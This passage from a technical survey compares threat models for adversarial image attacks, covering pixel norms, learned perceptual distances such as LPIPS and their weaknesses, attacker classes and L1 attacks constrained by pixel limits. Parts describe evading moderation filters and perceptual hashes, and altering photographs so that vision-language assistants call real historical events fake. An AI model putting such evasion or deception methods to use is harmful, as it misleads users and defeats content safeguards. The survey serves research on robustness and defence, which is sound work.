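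In the panda image, people noticed a shift in a 101-by-101-pixel square at a median of 6 levels and a shift of the whole picture only at 9.5. Changing more pixels can never reduce a norm, yet here it made the change harder to see, perhaps because the square had a visible edge. People noticed the one-step attack when it changed the panda's pixel values by about four levels on average. The usual ImageNet budget is also four levels, so the cube of radius 4/255 is roughly at the limit of visibility for this attack and well below the limit for a shift of the whole picture.

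Three alternatives to pixel norms also failed. One was the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one image's distribution of pixel values into the other's. Another was structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The third was the distance between the two images' 2,048 values in Inception V3's last hidden layer. On the macaw, scattered red dots became visible at a distance of 1.8 in that layer, while the multi-step attack became visible at 13.6. The attack was designed to fool Inception V3, so it is not surprising that it changed the network's internal values much more than equally visible dots did.

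The 3-norm varied less than the other measures across the barely noticeable images, but it still varied a lot. Three photographs are too few to show that the 3-norm is the best approximation, but they do refute the claim that one norm works for every image. The participants could also look back at the original photograph, which a person inspecting a suspicious file often can't do.

The study measured what people notice, so it doesn't undermine Goodfellow's defence of the cube as a region where labels can safely be copied even if the changes are visible. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) addresses labels more directly by proposing a set that follows the boundaries between classes in the training data. The set therefore extends further in some directions than in others and differs from image to image.

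### A distance built from a network's activations

Nobody can calculate how different two images look to a person, so Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS as a substitute. LPIPS, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, passes both images through a convolutional network and compares the activations in its layers. Each layer produces a grid, and the activations at each position in the grid show how strongly various patterns occur there.

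The calculation first scales the list at each position to an L2 length of 1. It then divides each layer's numbers by the square root of the number of positions, so that large grids do not dominate, and joins all the layers into one long vector $\phi(x)$. If $\hat g_l$ stands for the scaled activations of layer $l$, whose grid is $w_l$ wide and $h_l$ high, then

$$\phi(x)=\left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\dots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right),\qquad d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2 .$$

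Suppose a position has two activations, 3 and 4, which scale to 0.6 and 0.8. If an alteration changes them to 6 and 8, the scaled values stay the same and the position adds nothing to the distance. If it changes them to 4 and 3, the scaled values become 0.8 and 0.6, and the difference has a length of 0.28. LPIPS therefore depends on the mix of patterns at a position but not on their overall strength. The original version also weights the activations to fit human judgments, but Laidlaw and colleagues left out the weights.

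The neural perceptual threat model allows every image within an LPIPS distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. The CIFAR-10 experiments used $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and calculated the distance with AlexNet, an early convolutional network. If a change affected AlexNet's five convolutional layers equally, the activation vector at a typical position could turn by about 13 degrees within this limit.

In a test of LPIPS against human vision, people saw an original and an altered image for one second each, with a short blank between them, and said whether the two were the same. The test covered seven kinds of attack at three strengths each and collected about 14,000 answers. The average LPIPS distance for each attack and strength correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who saw a difference. SSIM and L2 distance correlated less strongly. These are averages over many images, so LPIPS can still be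 badly wrong about a particular image.

### Attacks and training within an LPIPS budget

An attacker in this model raises the classifier's error while keeping the LPIPS distance within the budget. For a very small step, the activations respond almost linearly, so a matrix $J$ can describe how much each one changes with each pixel value. The allowed steps are then those with $\|J\delta\|_2\le\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. This set is an ellipsoid, an L2 ball that is long in directions where AlexNet's activations barely respond and short where they respond strongly. The best step for a gradient $g$ points along

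$$(J^\top J)^{-1}g .$$

If $J$ were the identity matrix, this would be the ordinary L2 step. For a 224-by-224 colour image, $J^\top J$ has more than 22 billion entries, so the attack approximates the solution without writing the matrix out. The attack takes many steps and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

Their stronger method, the Lagrangian perceptual attack, drops the hard limit during the search. It looks for an altered image $\tilde x$ that maximises

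$$L(\tilde x)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ d(x,\tilde x)-\varepsilon\big),$$

where $L$ is high when the classifier is wrong. Images within the budget incur no penalty, and beyond it the penalty grows with the excess distance. The attack adjusts $\lambda$ until it finds a strong example that stays within the budget.

Perceptual adversarial training uses the same nested minimum and maximum as training on the cube, but with the LPIPS ball as the allowed set. The training images come from a faster version of the Lagrangian attack, which fixes the schedule for $\lambda$ and skips the final correction. Some images therefore land slightly outside the ball, but this does little harm in training. The distance can be computed with a separate AlexNet or with the network being trained. In the second case, the allowed set changes as the network learns.

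### Accuracy on attacks left out of training

Laidlaw and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them in four ways that perceptual training had not used. Besides L-infinity at 8/255 and L2 at 1, twice the usual budget, they used a spatial attack, which shifts pixels slightly, and a recolouring attack. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the union counts only images that withstand all four:

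| Trained against | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | Spatial | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity cube | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| L2 ball | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| Worst of all four attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| LPIPS, own activations | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

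On the three attacks that neither kind of network was trained on, the cube-trained network averaged 26 percent accuracy and the two perceptually trained ones averaged 51 and 55 percent. Against the spatial attack, perceptual training even beat training on that attack, which reached 53.9 percent. It also matched or beat training on the worst of the four attacks, and took about a quarter of the time. However, it lost around 20 points on the cube, and the AlexNet version lost 15 points on unaltered images.

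The gap was wider on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where a fifth attack altered the numbers JPEG compression uses to encode an image. The cube-trained network withstood all five attacks on 0.5 percent of images, compared with 12.3 percent for L2 training and 32.5 percent for perceptual training. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest this is because attacks that people find about equally visible have very different pixel norms but similar LPIPS distances. One moderate LPIPS budget therefore covers them all, whereas a pixel ball would have to be huge.

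A later comparison gives an example of this. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), attacks within 8/255 had an average LPIPS distance of 0.067, close to the 0.074 produced by cropping two pixels and resizing. Saving the image as a nearly lossless JPEG gave 0.006. (Versions of LPIPS differ in scale, so these figures can't be compared with the budget of 0.5.)

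Accuracy is still very low within the LPIPS ball itself. The Lagrangian attack reduced it to 9.8 percent for the best CIFAR-10 network and 2.4 percent for the best ImageNet network. The attack also succeeded more often than the others when people detected them at the same rate, with each attack tested on a network trained to resist it, so visible changes alone don't explain the low accuracy. Perceptual training also doesn't protect against every attack. On Croce and Hein's eight unfamiliar attacks, a perceptually trained network did worse than one trained on L1 and L-infinity.

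### Fooling the distance

LPIPS depends on a neural network, and small pixel changes can fool neural networks. If a perceptual distance is too large for images that look the same, the test leaves out attacks it should include. The test also penalises classifiers for changes people can see if the distance is too small for images that look different.

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, showed how easily the first failure occurs. They took 12,227 cases in which all the human judges agreed which of two distorted images was closer to a reference. They then altered the closer image until the measure ranked it as the more distant one. One attack could change every value by up to about 3.8 brightness levels, and another could change a single pixel. The table shows how often each measure agreed with people beforehand, and how many of those correct rankings each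 attack reversed:

| Measure | Agreed with people | Reversed by small changes | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 80% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 90% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 67% |

VGG is another convolutional network, and DISTS is a learned measure that compares structure and texture. LPIPS matched people's judgments of ordinary distortions better than L2 distance did, but it was much worse under attack. The DISTS results show that better agreement with people doesn't always come with greater weakness under attack, at least for small changes spread over the image. Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the alterations were invisible but didn't test this on participants. The images were only 64 pixels wide, so a single altered pixel may sometimes have been noticeable. The spread-out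 attack is therefore stronger evidence than the single-pixel one.

An attacker doesn't need to know which measure is in use. Ghildyal and Liu made images to fool LPIPS with AlexNet by shifting pixels and then adjusting their values. These images also reversed 43 percent of the correct rankings by LPIPS with VGG and 12 percent of those by L2 distance.

Newer measures have the same weakness. DreamSim combines three large vision networks and matches human choices on 96.2 percent of a test set called NIGHTS, where random guessing would score 50 percent. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) reports that perturbations of L2 length 0.5 cut DreamSim's score to 46.3 percent, and perturbations of length 2 cut it to 0.9 percent.

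Two images can also be close by a learned measure but look very different to people. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) changed a plain grey image to bring its activations in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, as close as possible to those of a photograph. The result looked like noise but was very similar to the photograph by CLIP's measure. They also tested a filter that labels a picture by finding the most similar image in a labelled collection. When the filter used DreamSim to measure similarity, changes within 8/255 cut the share of sexually explicit pictures it caught from 95.6 to 5.4 percent.

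A low perceptual score is weak evidence that an attack is invisible, especially if the attacker optimised the score. *DASH* (2025) deliberately optimises such scores by combining standard norm-based attacks, with measures such as SSIM and LPIPS as the budget. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* treats a lower LPIPS or DISTS score only as lower measured distortion and draws no conclusion about what people can see. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality measures because they can give conflicting results on adversarial images.

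### Measures that resist attack

One reply is to train the distance adversarially, as researchers do with classifiers. Ghazanfari and colleagues did this with LPIPS and called the result R-LPIPS. Croce and colleagues took CLIP networks that had adversarial training on ImageNet and tuned them on human choices from NIGHTS. Their comparison gives the percentage of human choices that each measure matched, before and after an attack of 4/255 on the reference image:

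| Measure | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| Robust CLIP | 95.0 | 87.2 | 74.7 | 29.2 |

Robust CLIP nearly solves the problem on NIGHTS, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. But NIGHTS tests similarity in features such as pose, shape and the number of objects. BAPPS, the source of Ghildyal and Liu's images, tests blur, noise and similar damage to small patches, which is closer to what a perturbation set has to measure. On BAPPS, the attack still reversed most of the correct choices.

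*BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) reports similar results. It tests how closely each distance's ranking of distorted images matches human ratings, with 1 for a perfect match. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, LPIPS fell from 0.89 to 0.24, and R-LPIPS reached only 0.27. A new form of adversarial training raised the scores under attack to 0.53 for LPIPS and 0.60 for BiRQA, the paper's own measure. Both scores are far better than without it but well below those on unattacked images.

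LipSim, which Ghazanfari and colleagues designed, replaces adversarial training with a guarantee. Its network can never move two outputs further apart than the L2 distance between the inputs, and its outputs all have length 1. It follows that

$$|d(x+\delta,x')-d(x,x')|\le\|\delta\|_2 ,$$

so a small perturbation can change the measured distance only slightly. The best version matched 82.9 percent of human choices on NIGHTS, and Ghazanfari and colleagues could prove that 66.4 percent would survive any perturbation of L2 length 0.14. At 0.42, a radius that still covers only a tiny cube at ImageNet's image size, the figure was 23.5 percent.

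Certified radii are also small for perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that websites use to recognise altered copies of known images. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) reports an average L2 radius of about 0.30 for its defended hashes.

These repairs also depend on pixel norms. Robust CLIP was trained on attacks within the L-infinity cube, and LipSim's guarantee holds for an L2 ball. An evaluator who uses either to define a perceptual set still relies on a pixel norm to decide which small changes should not affect the distance.

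### Proofs in LPIPS distance

A classifier can be provably robust to changes within a given LPIPS distance even if LPIPS itself is easy to fool. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, gave what they believed to be the first such proofs. Their classifier stores several learned points for each class in the space of AlexNet activations, where LPIPS is straight-line distance, and gives an image the label of the nearest point.

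Suppose the nearest point of the right class is 0.8 away and the nearest point of any other class is 1.4 away. A change of LPIPS size $r$ can increase the first distance and reduce the second by at most $r$ each, so the label can't change if $r$ is below half the difference, which is 0.3. Voráček and Hein extended the guarantee by using the fact that AlexNet's scaled activations are never negative and have fixed length at each position, which rules out many points that no image could reach.

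On CIFAR-10, the classifier labelled 80.3 percent of unaltered images correctly, and 70.3 percent under the Lagrangian attack. The proof guaranteed correct labels for 40.5 percent. The perceptually trained network of Laidlaw and colleagues scored 71.6 percent on unaltered images and 9.8 percent under the same attack, about a quarter of the accuracy that the proof guaranteed for the classifier.

Against the cube, the same classifier's accuracy was 49 percent at 1/255, 2 percent at 4/255 and zero at 8/255. Every image with an LPIPS guarantee therefore has a misclassified version within eight brightness levels, and the guarantee implies that this version lies outside the LPIPS ball. The ball excludes many changes that are small in every pixel value, which is the failure Ghildyal and Liu found. An attack on an unrelated network may barely change AlexNet's activations, but this classifier chooses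 its label from those activations, so an attacker has to change them a lot.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly all the images vulnerable to L2 or spatial attacks were also vulnerable to the Lagrangian attack. But attacks that succeed on the same image can alter it in different ways. Voráček and Hein concluded that it remains open whether robustness in LPIPS distance carries over to other threat models.

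## The case for starting from what attackers can do

Pixel norms and learned distances both describe an attacker who is given an image and must stay close to it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that few real attackers face this constraint. They counted well over fifty recent defence papers that assumed it, and hardly any discussed a real system where it would apply. Goodfellow, one of the five authors, had supplied much of the case for the cube in his earlier work.

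### Five kinds of constraint

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by whether they must start from an image they did not choose, and by what the result has to look like to people or still do:

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
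| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems ordinary to a person | A banned visitor's disguise, worn past a face-recognition camera and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain kind of content or function | Spam, or malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

The people who see the input have a different role in each case. Viewers of the pirated match are on the pirate's side and tolerate cropping, wide borders or a refilmed television screen. The guards are opponents, but they don't know every face on the banned list, so it doesn't matter to them how much the disguise changes the visitor's face. When a spammer draws an image from scratch, there is no original image to measure its distance from.

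Only the indistinguishable class resembles a small ball around an image. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service in which an attacker would need to make an indistinguishable change and found no convincing example. Subtle changes often help attackers, who can then deny what they did or repeat it for longer. But an attacker who can't manage a subtle change can still try an obvious one or start from another image. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* adds that usually nobody checks the inputs to systems that process millions of images.

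### From a system to a set

To get from a class to a perturbation set, an evaluator has to describe a particular system: what the attacker gains from a mistake, who else sees the image, and how many attempts the system allows. Consider a filter that blocks intimate pictures of a person posted to harass them. The harasser succeeds only if viewers recognise the person. If $g(x)$ is what people would say picture $x$ shows, the harasser may submit any image in

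$$\{x' : g(x')=g(x)\}$$

for any such picture $x$ in their possession. This set includes crops, borders, colour changes and scribbles in the background. The site might also ban an account after its first forbidden upload, which would make an attack that needs thousands of attempts useless.

Gilmer and colleagues tried a simple version of this attack on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within the cube of radius 0.3. They changed only background pixels, those more than two steps from any bright part of the digit. The digits stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a randomly placed line across the image also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts. A norm ball large enough to contain the background changes would also contain images of other digits, so no radius makes a norm ball a good model of this attacker.

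A description of the system may also show that the attacker doesn't need to fool a classifier. Researchers often justify studying small changes to images with the example of a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign. Someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, so the remedy may be to change how it drives.

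The simplest attack on a classifier, for an attacker who can choose the starting image, is to submit unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Training against the cube makes this easier because it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In Bunzel's comparison, CIFAR-10 models trained against the cube mislabelled 12.5 percent of these images on average, compared with about 5 percent for their counterparts trained normally, so the attacker would need about 8 attempts instead of 20.

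Goodfellow disagreed with the other authors on how much weight to give this. In Goodfellow's view, an attacker cares less about how many errors exist than about how easy they are to find and repeat, and defenders should estimate how often attackers will be present. Bunzel's averages allow a rough estimate. Cube training costs 7.6 points on unaltered images and gains about 53 points on attacked ones, since ordinary networks get almost none of those right. If a share $p$ of inputs comes from attackers who use the cube and all errors cost the same, training pays off when

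$$53.4\,p>7.6\,(1-p),$$

or when $p$ is above about 12 percent. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for one defence, with a threshold of 7.1 percent.

### Stickers and patches

An attacker with a sticker can change one part of a scene a great deal but cannot change the rest. This attacker's perturbation set contains every change confined to a region of limited size, whatever the values inside that region. The L-infinity cube of radius 8/255 excludes any sticker that changes even one value by more than eight levels, however small the sticker is.

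The L1 and L2 balls allow larger changes to a few pixels than the L-infinity cube does, but at the usual budgets they still exclude a sticker. Suppose a sticker covers 5 percent of a 224-by-224 image and changes every value under it by half the pixel range. The change has an L2 norm of about 43 and an L1 norm of about 3,760, while the usual ImageNet budgets are 2 for L2 and 255 for L1.

Physical attackers also face limits that no norm can describe. A sticker has to work from different distances and angles and in changing light. Gilmer and colleagues treat these limits separately from their five classes, because an attacker in any class may have to work through a physical object.

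### Attackers who want to keep the picture

An attacker who uploads forbidden images past a moderation filter belongs in the content-preserving class, because the changes can be very visible as long as the audience can still recognise the content. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, describe an uploader who alters an image just enough to pass the filter while keeping its content recognisable. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, found that simple edits got some forbidden images past three commercial moderation services, although people could still tell what the images showed.

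Someone attacking a perceptual hash similarly wants to upload a copy that no longer matches the stored fingerprint. *Double Down on Defense* gives evading copyright and re-uploading removed material as motives. A pirate may care about picture quality, but the audience doesn't see the copy next to the original, so the change doesn't have to be invisible.

*Double Down on Defense* also shows that a defence against L2 attacks can make ordinary cropping far more effective at evading an image hash. Its defence combines randomized smoothing with a small protective change to each image before publication. Across eight hashes, it cut the success rate of L2 attackers who knew the whole system from 98.6 to 11.8 percent. But for a hash called SSCD, the mildest crop tested, which kept 90 percent of each side, prevented a match in 2 percent of cases without the defence and 79 percent with it.

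Attackers have a better reason to keep changes small when they target assistants that answer questions about pictures. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) slightly altered photographs so that commercial models responded as if they had been shown something else. Six models were shown eight altered photographs of well-documented historical events and called the event fake in 37.5 to 100 percent of queries. The deception depends on users believing that the model sees what they see, and an obviously doctored photograph would expose it. A dishonest seller who alters a product photograph to mislead a shopping assistant also needs it to look routine to anyone who investigates later.

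Attackers can therefore have a real motive to keep their changes small, and Gilmer and colleagues had allowed that such a case might emerge. But the altered picture usually only has to look ordinary, not indistinguishable from the original, because these attackers choose their own photograph and most users never see the unaltered version. Most of these attacks therefore belong to the non-suspicious class. Famous photographs are a partial exception, since viewers may remember the original.

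### The budgets in these papers

The two defence papers, on detecting attacks and on hashes, limit the attacker with an L2 ball. The paper on assistants uses the cube, including for its tests of moderation. The last column converts each budget into brightness levels, assuming that every value moves equally and that the ImageNet images have the usual 224 by 224 pixels:

| Use | Norm | Budgets | Levels per value |
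|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting attacks, ImageNet tests | L2 | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.07 to 0.66 |
| Perceptual hashes, 512 by 512 pixels | L2 | 40, 90 and 180 | 11.5, 26 and 52 |
| Deceiving assistants | L-infinity | 8/255 and 32/255 | 8 and 32 |

Both L2 papers describe evading moderation as a threat, but the smallest hash budget allows 17 times as much change per value as the largest detection budget.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues let the defender announce a radius as the level of protection, choosing the largest one at which the detector doesn't reject too many harmless images. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected about 15 percent of unaltered images at a radius of 0.05, 30 percent at 0.1 and 93 percent at 0.5. A version for the cube rejected 90.5 percent at 2/255. The radius is therefore set by what the detector can handle, and an uploader has no reason to stay within it. Zhang,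 Zhu and colleagues claim no protection beyond the announced radius. They say that L2 covers threats such as stickers on traffic signs, but the sticker described above has an L2 norm of 43, far beyond their largest ImageNet radius.

*Double Down on Defense* calls its three budgets "operating points" and argues that attackers sacrifice more picture quality when they use larger ones. On undefended hashes, the structural similarity between the attacked image and the original, which is 1 for identical images, fell from about 0.62 at the smallest budget to 0.17 at the largest. Viewers would have to judge whether the picture is still acceptable, and their judgment would depend on what they want from it. The certified radius of about 0.3 is more than 130 times smaller than the smallest budget tested. The defence uses a cube of radius 16/255 for its own protective changes, which must not spoil the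 published image.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues normally used a budget of 8/255 but raised it to 32/255 for some pictures with prominent text. These pictures were harder to attack, presumably because the models read the words. They chose the larger budget to suit what the attack needed, although the limit that matters for their threat is how much alteration a user would overlook.

### Whether such threats can be scored

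The spread of budgets supports the main objection to the security view. Readers can't compare results if every paper describes its own attacker, and no program can decide whether an altered image has kept its content. Gilmer and colleagues concede that realistic constraints are hard to formalise and that the norm ball's quantifiable rules made follow-up research easier.

Proponents of this approach reply that a precise measure of robustness under the wrong threat model doesn't help anyone decide whether to deploy a system. The MNIST network, for example, had the best record against perturbations within the L-infinity cube but failed completely against scribbles in the background.

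Cube scores are still relevant because they set a ceiling on how well a filter can do against attackers who can edit files freely. But a platform can't use them to tell which of two filters will do better against people who crop and recolour their pictures.

Gilmer and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. Researchers would agree on families of edits that preserve content, leave one or more families out of training, and test the classifier on those. The audit by Alecci and colleagues resembles such a test. They applied the same seven edits to all three services, using the strongest version of each adjustable edit that kept structural similarity above a set level. This let them compare the services without a pixel norm or access to the services' internals.

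A fixed list of edits tests only attacks that take little effort, and a determined attacker may find a change that nobody listed. Evaluators also have to decide what goes on the list, and a description of the system helps them choose. They should test a filter for uploaded files on crops and colour changes, and a road-sign classifier on stickers, dirt and poor light.

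## How pixel limits and image structure change the three shapes

The cube, the L2 ball and the L1 ball let every pixel value rise or fall by whatever the budget permits. But in a real image, values must stay between 0 and 1, an ordinary file stores only whole brightness levels, and a viewer sees each pixel next to its neighbours. At the usual budgets, the limits at 0 and 1 barely change the cube but cut off every corner of the L1 ball, which affects how an L1 attack should work and how far to trust older L1 scores.

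### The cube and the image box

The set of valid images is itself a cube, the image box, in which every value lies between 0 and 1. An L-infinity attacker has to stay inside both cubes, so each altered value $z_i$ must satisfy

$$\max(0,\,x_i-\varepsilon)\ \le\ z_i\ \le\ \min(1,\,x_i+\varepsilon).$$

These intervals again form a box, usually with sides of unequal length, so clipping each value to its own interval gives exactly the nearest allowed image.

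Pixel values close to black or white have less room to change. At a budget of 8/255, a mid-grey value can take 17 levels, a value five levels above black can take 14, and a black value can take only 9. This limits the attacker little in most photographs. If an image's values are spread evenly between black and white, an attacker who tries to move each one eight levels in a chosen direction loses only 1.6 percent of the movement on average.

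The loss is much larger for handwritten digits, where most pixels are black and most of the rest are nearly white. In a purely black-and-white picture, each pixel can move in only one direction, so the original sits at a corner of the allowed set instead of its centre, and the set's sides are half as long. If a linear classifier's weights are unrelated to where the ink is, about half of the moves the attacker wants are impossible, so the attack gains about half as much. Random noise also turns the black background grey, because uniform noise between -0.3 and 0.3 brightens black pixels by 0.075 on average once the result is clipped to the image box.

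### The L1 ball loses its corners

A corner of the L1 ball puts the whole budget on one color value of one pixel. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 12, but no value can change by more than 1, so none of the ball's 6,144 corners is a valid image. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein therefore studied the part of the ball inside the image box, which is the set available to an L1 attacker.

For a two-pixel image with values (0.9, 0.5) and an L1 budget of 0.5, the ideal ball is a diamond whose right-hand corner, at (1.4, 0.5), is outside the image box. Limiting the first pixel to at most 1 cuts off that corner and leaves a pentagon with new corners at (1, 0.9) and (1, 0.1).

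Suppose an attack step lands at (1.5, 1.0), outside the pentagon. Two earlier L1 attacks, SLIDE by Tramèr and Boneh and another by Maini and colleagues, returned to the allowed set in two stages. They first found the nearest point of the full diamond, here (1.2, 0.7), and then clipped it to the image box, which gives (1.0, 0.7). The result is a valid image, but it uses only 0.3 of the 0.5 budget, because clipping removed the 0.2 by which the first coordinate exceeded the pixel limit.

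The exact projection finds the nearest point of the pentagon directly. Let $\gamma_i$ be the room that value $i$ has in the direction of the proposed change, and let $u$ be the point where the step landed. The projection changes each value by

$$\max\big(0,\ \min(|u_i-x_i|-\lambda,\ \gamma_i)\big)$$

in that direction. If these changes fit the budget with $\lambda=0$, nothing more is needed. Otherwise $\lambda$ is the number that makes them add up to exactly the budget. In the example $\lambda$ is 0.1. The first value has room for only 0.1, the second changes by 0.4, and the attack arrives at the corner (1.0, 0.9) with its budget fully spent. Sorting the values is enough to find $\lambda$, so the exact method takes about as long as projecting onto the diamond alone.

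Croce and Hein proved that the two-stage result is always at least as close to the original in L1 distance as the exact projection, and strictly closer under mild conditions. They also simulated attack steps on random images of about CIFAR-10's size. After steps that changed fewer than 50 values, the exact projection stayed on the surface of the L1 ball, while the two-stage result fell far inside it. SLIDE changes 31 values per step, so it rarely reached the outer part of the allowed set, where the most damaging images are likely to be.

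### How many values an L1 step should change

In the L1 ball without pixel limits, the best step against a linear classifier changes only the value with the largest weight. Inside the image box, the attacker can change that value only until it reaches black or white, then must move on to the value with the next largest weight, and so on until the budget runs out. If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each has room for a change of 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 is enough to change about 24 of them. Croce and Hein calculated the exact average as 24.67. In a black-and-white picture, where each value has room for a change of 1, the same budget would reverse exactly 12 pixel values.

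The image box therefore weakens an L1 attack most when the gradient is concentrated in a few values. The table gives the gain for a gradient of length 1 spread evenly over $k$ values of a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, where each value has room for 0.5 in either direction:

| Values $k$ | L1 at 12, ideal ball | L1 at 12, inside the image box | L-infinity at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
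| 4 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| 24 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.31 |
| 383 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The L1 attack gains most when the gradient covers 24 values rather than one. The cube still overtakes it at about 383 values, because by then each value moves only 0.03 and none comes near black or white.

An attack on a deep network takes many steps, and the best number of values to change per step depends on the network and the image. Croce and Hein ran SLIDE with different fixed numbers against a CIFAR-10 network that had been trained on the cube:

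| Values changed per step | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 3 | 41.4% |
| 9 | 29.9% |
| 31 | 19.7% |
| 92 | 24.2% |
| 307 | 64.4% |
| Adjusted during the attack | 13.1% |

A poor choice could make this network look more than three times as robust as a good choice would. The last row is L1-APGD, the paper's own attack. It starts by changing a fifth of all values at each step to explore the set quickly, then reduces that number based on how many values the best perturbation so far has changed. Towards the end, the number of values it changes is typically about twice the budget, close to the calculated average. The stronger version first searches balls of three times and then twice the budget, because points on the edge of the allowed set are easier to reach from a larger set that contains them.

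The image box also mattered for attacks that don't use gradients. The Square Attack changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that help the attack. Clipping its candidates to the image box had worked for L-infinity and L2 but did poorly for L1. Croce and Hein fixed this by tripling each proposed change and projecting the result exactly onto the intersection of the L1 ball and the image box.

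### How far earlier L1 scores were too high

Croce and Hein combined these attacks into the L1 version of AutoAttack and ran it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 12. They compared the results with the robust accuracies reported in the papers that introduced each network. Maini and colleagues had trained two of the networks, AVG and MSD, against all three balls, and Madaan and colleagues had trained a third against all three as well. Xu and Yang had aimed for robustness on the cube, as had Kim and colleagues.

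| Network | Originally reported | SLIDE | L1 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | 55.0% | 55.1% | 51.9% |
| AVG | 54.0% | 52.3% | 46.8% |
| MSD | 53.0% | 51.7% | 46.5% |
| Xu and Yang | 59.6% | 13.9% | 7.6% |
| Kim and colleagues, retrained | 81.2% | 19.9% | 15.1% |

The three multi-norm networks lost three to seven points. The other two lost more than 50, but ignoring the image box can't explain most of that. SLIDE, which uses the older projection, already brought both networks below 20 percent, so the original tests must have had other weaknesses. The comparison for the last network is also indirect, because Kim and colleagues could not share their original and Croce and Hein had to train a new one with the published code.

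Even for the multi-norm networks, the projection explains only part of the drop. Using the exact projection improved SLIDE slightly, and L1-APGD gained more by adjusting its step size and the number of values it changed.

A weak attack does more harm in training than in testing. When Croce and Hein trained a network on ten-step SLIDE attacks, its accuracy under L1-APGD suddenly fell to near zero, although the network still resisted SLIDE. Training on L1-APGD avoided this collapse and produced a network with 60.3 percent robust accuracy. Croce and Hein had no firm explanation, but suspected that SLIDE's perturbations all change similar numbers of values, so the network never learns to resist the other allowed perturbations.

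The image box also allows stronger robustness proofs. Randomized smoothing normally guards against every point of the L1 ball, including points that aren't valid images, which a defender could reject. *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voráček and Hein, 2023) derives formulas that leave those points out, which significantly increases the certified L1 robustness without changing the classifier.

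### Whole brightness levels

Most attacks treat pixel values as real numbers, but a deployed classifier usually receives an image file whose pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) explains that converting an adversarial image to a valid file and back changes it slightly, so it may no longer fool the classifier.

Rounding to 8-bit pixel values affects the cube least of the three shapes. The cube's limit is usually a whole number of levels, so its corners are valid 8-bit images, and rounding any other point up or down keeps it inside the cube. But rounding can push a perturbation out of the L1 ball. If an attacker spreads an L1 budget of 12, measured on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by 0.996 of a level. Rounding each change to a full level raises the total to 12.05.

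In an 8-bit image file, the smallest possible change to a value is 1/255, so an L1 budget also limits how many values an attack can change. A budget of 12 allows at most 3,060 changes, twelve fewer than the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. The usual ImageNet budget of 255 allows at most 65,025 changes, or 43 percent of the values, whereas an L-infinity attack can change all of them.

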